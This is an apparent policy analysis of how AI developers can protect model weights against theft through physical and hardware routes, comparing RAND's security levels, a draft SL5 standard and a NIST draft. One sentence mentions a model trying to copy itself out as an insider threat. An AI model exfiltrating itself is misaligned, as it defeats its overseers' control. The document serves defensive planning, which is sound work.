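| EMB3D | A device's properties | Research is enough | No | No | Yes | No | Mainly protection, not detection |
| PACT | A burglar's technique | No real case needed | Yes | Only on the victim's site | No | No | Names the doors and sensors involved |
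| Joint Interpretation Library | A complete attack on one product | A test or a reasoned estimate | Opening the device, not the building | No | No guidance yet on software attacks | Effort, not likelihood | No |

CAPEC-522 best describes the network card attack, and SP 800-161 gives the most practical basis for preventing it. EMB3D covers what the card does inside the server, and ATT&CK covers the attacker's use of the network afterward. A developer could combine the four, but would have to make most of the connections itself. MITRE links CAPEC to ATT&CK, but the four frameworks share no label that the developer could use to trace an altered card from the stolen purchase order to the theft of the key.

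The frameworks also can't show how often anyone alters a shipment. CAPEC's "low" is a judgment, and the points for effort measure only how hard an attack is. Better scoring can't fix this, because nobody knows how many servers arrive with altered parts. A company that thoroughly examined a random sample of 300 servers from its own deliveries and found nothing could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a hundred had been altered. That would be evidence against widespread tampering, but the company could easily have missed a single server altered by an intelligence service.

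The frameworks also don't describe in enough detail what a swapped card looks like. At the 2022 talk, an audience member asked for CAPEC to include signs that an attack had already happened. Martin replied that people had tried about a dozen years earlier to create a standard way of recording signs like a broken seal, but that no one was yet recording them automatically. The developer would need photographs, X-rays and firmware hashes of the genuine card to recognize a convincing copy, or a secret key inside the card that a copy could not reproduce. Most of these can come only from the card's manufacturer.

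The developer has to work out for itself whether the altered card could reach the weights, because all the frameworks would classify the swap the same way whether or not it could. The swap may yield nothing useful if the server's memory filter blocks the card or if confidential computing keeps the key encrypted in memory.

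## What do AI data center standards require against these routes?

Most existing standards are of limited help to a developer deciding which guards, walls and chips to pay for. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the standards data centers use most were not designed with AI training in mind. More specific guidance has appeared since 2024, all of it voluntary. RAND published a graded list of measures, a nonprofit group drafted a standard for the highest grade, and NIST released a first analysis of AI data centers.

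### How RAND's measures grow with the attacker

RAND's five security levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything listed for SL1 to SL3. The table shows the main physical and hardware measures that each level adds.

| Level | The building and the people in it | The hardware and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data center | Modern devices with a root of trust |
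| SL2 | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a log of visitors | Reviews of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | A guard or lock at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorized devices | Security-minded choice of hardware, a supply chain as secure as the developer itself |
| SL4 | More guards, a log of all access, a ban on devices near the weights | Confidential computing, protection against the simplest emissions attacks, audits of the code in hardware |
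| SL5 | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspections of devices | Hardware from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier, formal verification of key parts |

RAND assigns measures to security levels largely by the scores in its catalog. It finds the weakest grade of attacker that scores above 1 on the route a measure should block, then places the measure at the security level with the same number. Side channels, for example, score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defenses against emissions begin at SL4. Corrupted suppliers score 2 for OC2, and reviews of suppliers begin at SL2.

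RAND did not apply the rule mechanically and also considered how the measures work together. It includes guards at SL2, although an OC2 attacker scores only 1 for direct physical access. Even an amateur scores 2 for leaving a device where staff will plug it in, but RAND does not include sweeps for unauthorized devices until SL3.

Under this rule, changing one score can move a group of defenses to a different security level. OC3 attackers score 1 for penetrating hardware security, so defenses against this attack start at SL4. If RAND raised that score to 2 because of TEE.fail, the same defenses would start at SL3.

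SL3 is also the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at SL2 but leaves them out of that level's threat model. The security supervisor who let hackers into the Sumitomo Mitsui bank could have gotten past SL2's guards and visitor log, since he was in charge of that kind of protection. SL3 adds an insider threat program, tests of the building's physical security, and a requirement that devices prove their identity before joining the network. This requirement would have hindered the DarkVishnya thieves, who plugged laptops into meeting-room sockets.

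RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25 percent at SL3, about 6 percent at SL4 and 0.4 percent at SL5. Real layers are seldom so independent; for example, a government that can give orders to the operator could get past several at once.

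At SL4, RAND calls for hardware, rather than software alone, to enforce protection at the most critical points. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. The attacks of 2025 showed that someone who can open a server may be able to defeat confidential computing, so the guards and the ban on devices near the weights must protect it too.

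The experts agreed much less about the higher levels as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules.

### A draft standard for the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, which wants frontier AI infrastructure to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, so it keeps NIST's wording and adds stricter instructions for AI.

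The attacker in the draft's threat model is RAND's OC5. The draft mainly aims to protect a company whose models can nearly carry out AI research by themselves. Such a company would get more of its value from internal research than from paying customers, so the draft covers research, inputs and outputs as well as weights, and sabotage as well as theft. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although version 0.1 has no specific measures against this.

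The protected network has no connection to the outside world, so a developer could train models on it and use them internally but could not run a public chatbot there.

The physical rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which sets the requirements for rooms where US agencies handle sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and power conditioning keeps information from leaking through the electricity supply. People enter one at a time through two interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices.

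The robbers at C I Host avoided the doors by cutting through a wall. ICD 705 would have required motion sensors inside the room and guards who could respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. In five minutes, a thief copying at 1 gigabyte per second could take 300 gigabytes, or about a fifth of Kimi K3. The thief could also pull out a drive in that time, but the guards' speed matters less if every drive is encrypted.

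Only people with the highest of five private clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. This protects against a lone technician installing an interposer better than cameras can, as long as the second person understands what the first is doing. Candidates fill in a form modeled on the one for US security clearances, but the vetting is weaker than the government's because the company can check the form only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this vetting is enough for SL5 without the government's help.

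They are also unsure about letting developers accredit their own facilities. In their version of ICD 705, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, and that official may have an interest in opening it on time.

**Weight Enclaves.** Inside the protected network, systems that directly use the weights are kept in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within one building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls all the software. Each developer sets its own limit. For the theft of Kimi K3's files to take at least ten years, the limit would have to be about 5 kilobytes, or roughly 900 English words, a second. That could be enough for a research team that reads summaries of experiments. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers and combining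 results before they leave.

Anything larger must leave on encrypted drives. This reduces the risk of theft over a network but creates a physical risk, because couriers will sometimes carry a full set of weights out of the building. A thief who steals the drive can't read the weights if the key travels separately.

Shielded racks give the enclave a second barrier against eavesdropping. The specification calls for them to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Network cables from the enclave that leave a Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. For US intelligence facilities, that rule applies only to unencrypted traffic.

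The draft asks for accelerators that protect the weights even when the rest of the server is compromised. Each accelerator would control access to its own memory, encrypt its links to other accelerators, run only signed code, and detect tampering. It might also erase its secrets if someone opened it.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short partly because their memory isolation depends on protected software on the main processor, the same kind of dependence that the TEE.fail team exploited. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for accelerators that does not require trust in the main processor.

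### Buying hardware for an SL5 site

For the hardware supply chain, Thiergart and colleagues mostly refer developers to NIST's SP 800-161 and highlight the parts they consider important. Developers should keep a list of suppliers ranked by importance and use contracts that hold subcontractors to the same security rules. They should examine critical parts with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterward. They should also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work.

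These inspections could catch an altered card, but testing a sample of accelerators is a poor defense against interdiction because an intelligence service may alter only one shipment. The draft adds no instructions for the journey from factory to data center. Its guidance for chip makers on preventing tampering covers design, manufacturing and integration, while delivery is mentioned only in the accompanying NIST text.

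Using several suppliers can make links between sites safer but put weights on accelerators at greater risk. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different manufacturers, in series, on every link between sites. A spy could read the traffic only if both were corrupt. If each manufacturer had an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both were would be 1 percent. But each accelerator decrypts the weights it works on, so if a developer ran complete copies of a model on two brands, one corrupt brand would be enough to expose them. With the same odds for each brand, the chance that at least one was corrupt would be 19 percent. Using several accelerator suppliers mainly protects against a shortage, or against one supplier's flaw stopping all work.

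RAND has the strictest requirement, which is to buy hardware only from an extremely reliable source or make it in-house. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, notes that more AI companies are designing their own chips. These companies can choose their chips' security features, but they usually still depend on someone else's factory. Thiergart and colleagues think the US government's program of trusted chip factories could supply some components, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

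Another approach is to restrict where components come from. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage sourcing from China. This could reduce the Chinese government's influence over the hardware. But a supplier's nationality is an imperfect guide to who controls it. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and rigged the encryption machines it sold to other governments.

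### What has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to adopt the whole standard now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the goal as three to six months.

Six months is too short to build a shielded hall or design a chip. Security features must be designed into a chip before it is manufactured, and Thiergart and colleagues expect them to take years to develop. A developer that waits until it needs SL5 will have to use whatever chips are on sale. The building also needs early planning, since shielding works best when the builders include it from the start.

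The case for waiting is that the requirements may change. The draft doesn't settle how much shielding the racks need, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how sites can safely share power and cooling. A company that builds before these questions are settled could spend heavily on walls that don't match the final requirements. It could reduce that risk by starting with the parts least likely to change, such as a site with enough land around it and a structure strong enough to support shielding added later.

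The hardest open question is how to train a model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together almost in real time. The SL5 draft would prohibit sites from exchanging that much data over a cable, even an encrypted one. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative alternative in which sites train separately and exchange their updates once a day on physical drives. They acknowledge that this may prove infeasible, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough.

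### RAND's restricted data center

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, presents a design for an SL5 facility that operators could build now with proven technology.

The facility would only run finished models. RAND's design divides it into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source on one side of an optical fiber and a sensor on the other, so no software fault can send anything back. The facility still needs a path out for the models' answers, and a thief could try to send the weights through it. The design therefore also relies on communication rules that engineers have verified mathematically.

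In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (March 2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices for protecting an AI data center from a state. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps the data center had to perform, and removed every step and feature it could do without. They treated the data center as a factory and concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose site has limited potential.

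| Choice | What Comer and Young decided | Effect on physical and hardware routes |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Work can be delayed or intermittent | Staff can stop the machines for an inspection |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | An implant has no network through which to report |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | Fewer parts in which to hide something |
| Deliveries | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to alter a shipment |
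| People | Few staff on site | Fewer insiders to recruit |

The last column is an inference from their choices. The restrictions on deliveries may be hard to follow. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and every replacement part is another shipment that someone could intercept. An operator could store inspected spares on site before opening, or accept that the facility will slowly lose capacity. A site with few staff also has fewer people to notice an intruder and to cover tasks that require two people.

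### Why RAND's two judgments differ

The 2024 and 2026 judgments are mostly compatible because they concern different tasks. In 2024, RAND considered five settings, including training, research and a service open to the public, and assumed that models would be online nearly all the time. It judged that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It also called for more research into how companies could serve customers at SL5.

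The 2026 design drops most of those requirements. Its operators accept limited connections, unchanging software, and tight restrictions on who and what may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that these restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses. No one has yet shown that such a facility can withstand an attack by a state. RAND recommends developing a detailed design and a prototype next.

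The facility also protects only the copy of the weights inside it. The model must first be trained, usually on a much larger and busier cluster that needs frequent repairs and new software. A state that found the restricted facility too difficult to attack could instead target the training cluster, a checkpoint or a backup. The design is therefore most useful for a model whose other copies are equally well protected, or one that a government has trained and stored in secret.

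RAND and the SL5 Task Force seem to disagree about whether today's hardware is good enough. RAND is ready to build now, while Thiergart and colleagues want accelerator features that will take years to develop. They may differ partly because a facility with fixed software and almost no connections gives an attacker fewer ways to take over the server around the accelerator. One-way links make it harder for a hidden implant to send anything out, but they can't verify that the accelerator was genuine when it arrived.

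### NIST's first draft

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's first publication toward them was Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239, which it released on July 27, 2026, for comment until September 25. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data center security still lacks established standards and best practices.

The draft covers only the computing environment. It excludes the site's perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST plans to address in related work. The draft therefore doesn't cover most of the routes that begin with a burglar, a courier or a dishonest technician.

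Guo and Tomlinson nevertheless describe several threats to hardware. They warn that the rush for AI equipment has left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured, and that states target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors. They rank firmware threats among the most significant and discuss the baseboard management controller and the startup firmware. They also note that an accelerator's memory may still hold traces of one customer's data when the next customer starts using it.

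The NIST draft's main remedies for hardware threats are a root of trust and confidential computing. It says confidential computing isolates data from the data center's own operators, and makes no exception for an operator who opens the server. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, however, exclude physical attacks like those of 2025 from their threat models. Someone who read only the draft could therefore overestimate how much confidential computing protects. NIST could fix this by adding one sentence to the final version.

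The table compares the measures for some of the main routes.

| Route | RAND's SL5 list, 2024 | SL5 draft, 2026 | NIST draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Much heavier guarding, supervised access | Sealed rooms, interlocking doors, alarms | Out of scope |
| Equipment altered in transit | Strict limits on hardware suppliers | Inspection before first use | Names hardware backdoors, leaves the supply chain to later work |
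| Malicious firmware | Code audits, from SL4 | Signed firmware, attestation | Root of trust |
| Interposer on a server | Device inspections, confidential computing | Two people present, tamper protection for accelerators | Confidential computing |
| Radio emissions | Advanced side-channel defenses | Shielded rooms and racks | Names side channels, no shielding |

The tamper protection in the SL5 draft covers accelerators, but the 2025 interposers attacked the main processor's memory. To prevent that attack, an SL5 site would depend mainly on controlling who can reach the server. Keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator, as Thiergart and colleagues require, would also help.

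NIST is considering the missing subjects. Its *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced an online workshop for July 22 and 23 on topics that included supply chains, construction, and physical and personnel security. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and NIST's own framework for AI data center standards. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented AI705, an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centers. A speaker from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which publishes ICD 705, gave the opening remarks. The agenda does not show which measures NIST will recommend.

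A voluntary NIST document can become binding through government contracts. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that government contractors already have to follow SP 800-53 and that some purchases require SP 800-161. The firm expects that the final version of SP 800-239 may also be written into contracts. If that happened before NIST finished its work on buildings and supply chains, contractors would have to meet detailed rules for their servers but not for the buildings that house them.

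### What developers' promises cover

The security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind all contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft says that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it, so contributing is not a commitment to follow it. The confidential inference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic is also research rather than a commitment. Anthropic's limits on outbound traffic do not prevent someone from physically removing a drive.

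AI companies' voluntary safety policies often define their security goals by the attackers they intend to stop, so readers can infer what a promise leaves out. A company that promises security equivalent to SL3 is promising to resist criminals, terrorists and insiders, but not a foreign intelligence agency's ordinary operations (OC4) or top-priority ones (OC5). It also need not ban devices near the weights, defend against emissions or use confidential computing, because RAND introduces these measures at SL4.

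RAND noted in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. It is hard for outsiders to check a policy that names an attacker but not the measures against it. For example, two companies could both promise to stop criminal gangs while only one sweeps its server rooms for unknown devices.

Some companies may have had trouble with much more basic measures. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A thief who can take a readable copy from a laptop doesn't need to enter a data center. RAND's SL2 requires a company to keep weights only on servers.

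### Cost and feasibility

The SL5 draft contains no cost estimate for a compliant site. RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level. Its experts argued most about measures that would slow down staff. They disagreed, for instance, about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. Some experts thought limits on output were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

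Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because every program there would need testing and a signature first. Experiments that don't touch the weights directly could run more freely elsewhere on the protected network. For a company competing to release the next model, a delay of days in each experiment might matter more than the price of a shielded room.

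Many of the physical measures are feasible now. Government buildings already use escorts, device sweeps, interlocking doors and alarmed rooms, and a developer can introduce some of these without waiting for a supplier. Inspecting incoming hardware is harder because it depends on the manufacturer's help. Adding new accelerator features is hardest because only chip makers can provide them, and most developers have little influence over their plans.

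It makes sense to start with the measures that protect against several kinds of attacker. Removing stray copies of the weights, encrypting every drive and requiring two people to be present when a server is open would hinder thieves, dishonest technicians and foreign agents. Shielding against radio emissions protects mainly against states, and the published experiments are still far from recovering a frontier model's weights. But shielding is difficult to add later, so a company planning a new building may have to decide on it before the threat is clear.

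Time may be as much of a constraint as money. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. Their standard is meant mainly for that situation, and their target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably be able to automate its own research before any developer reaches SL5.
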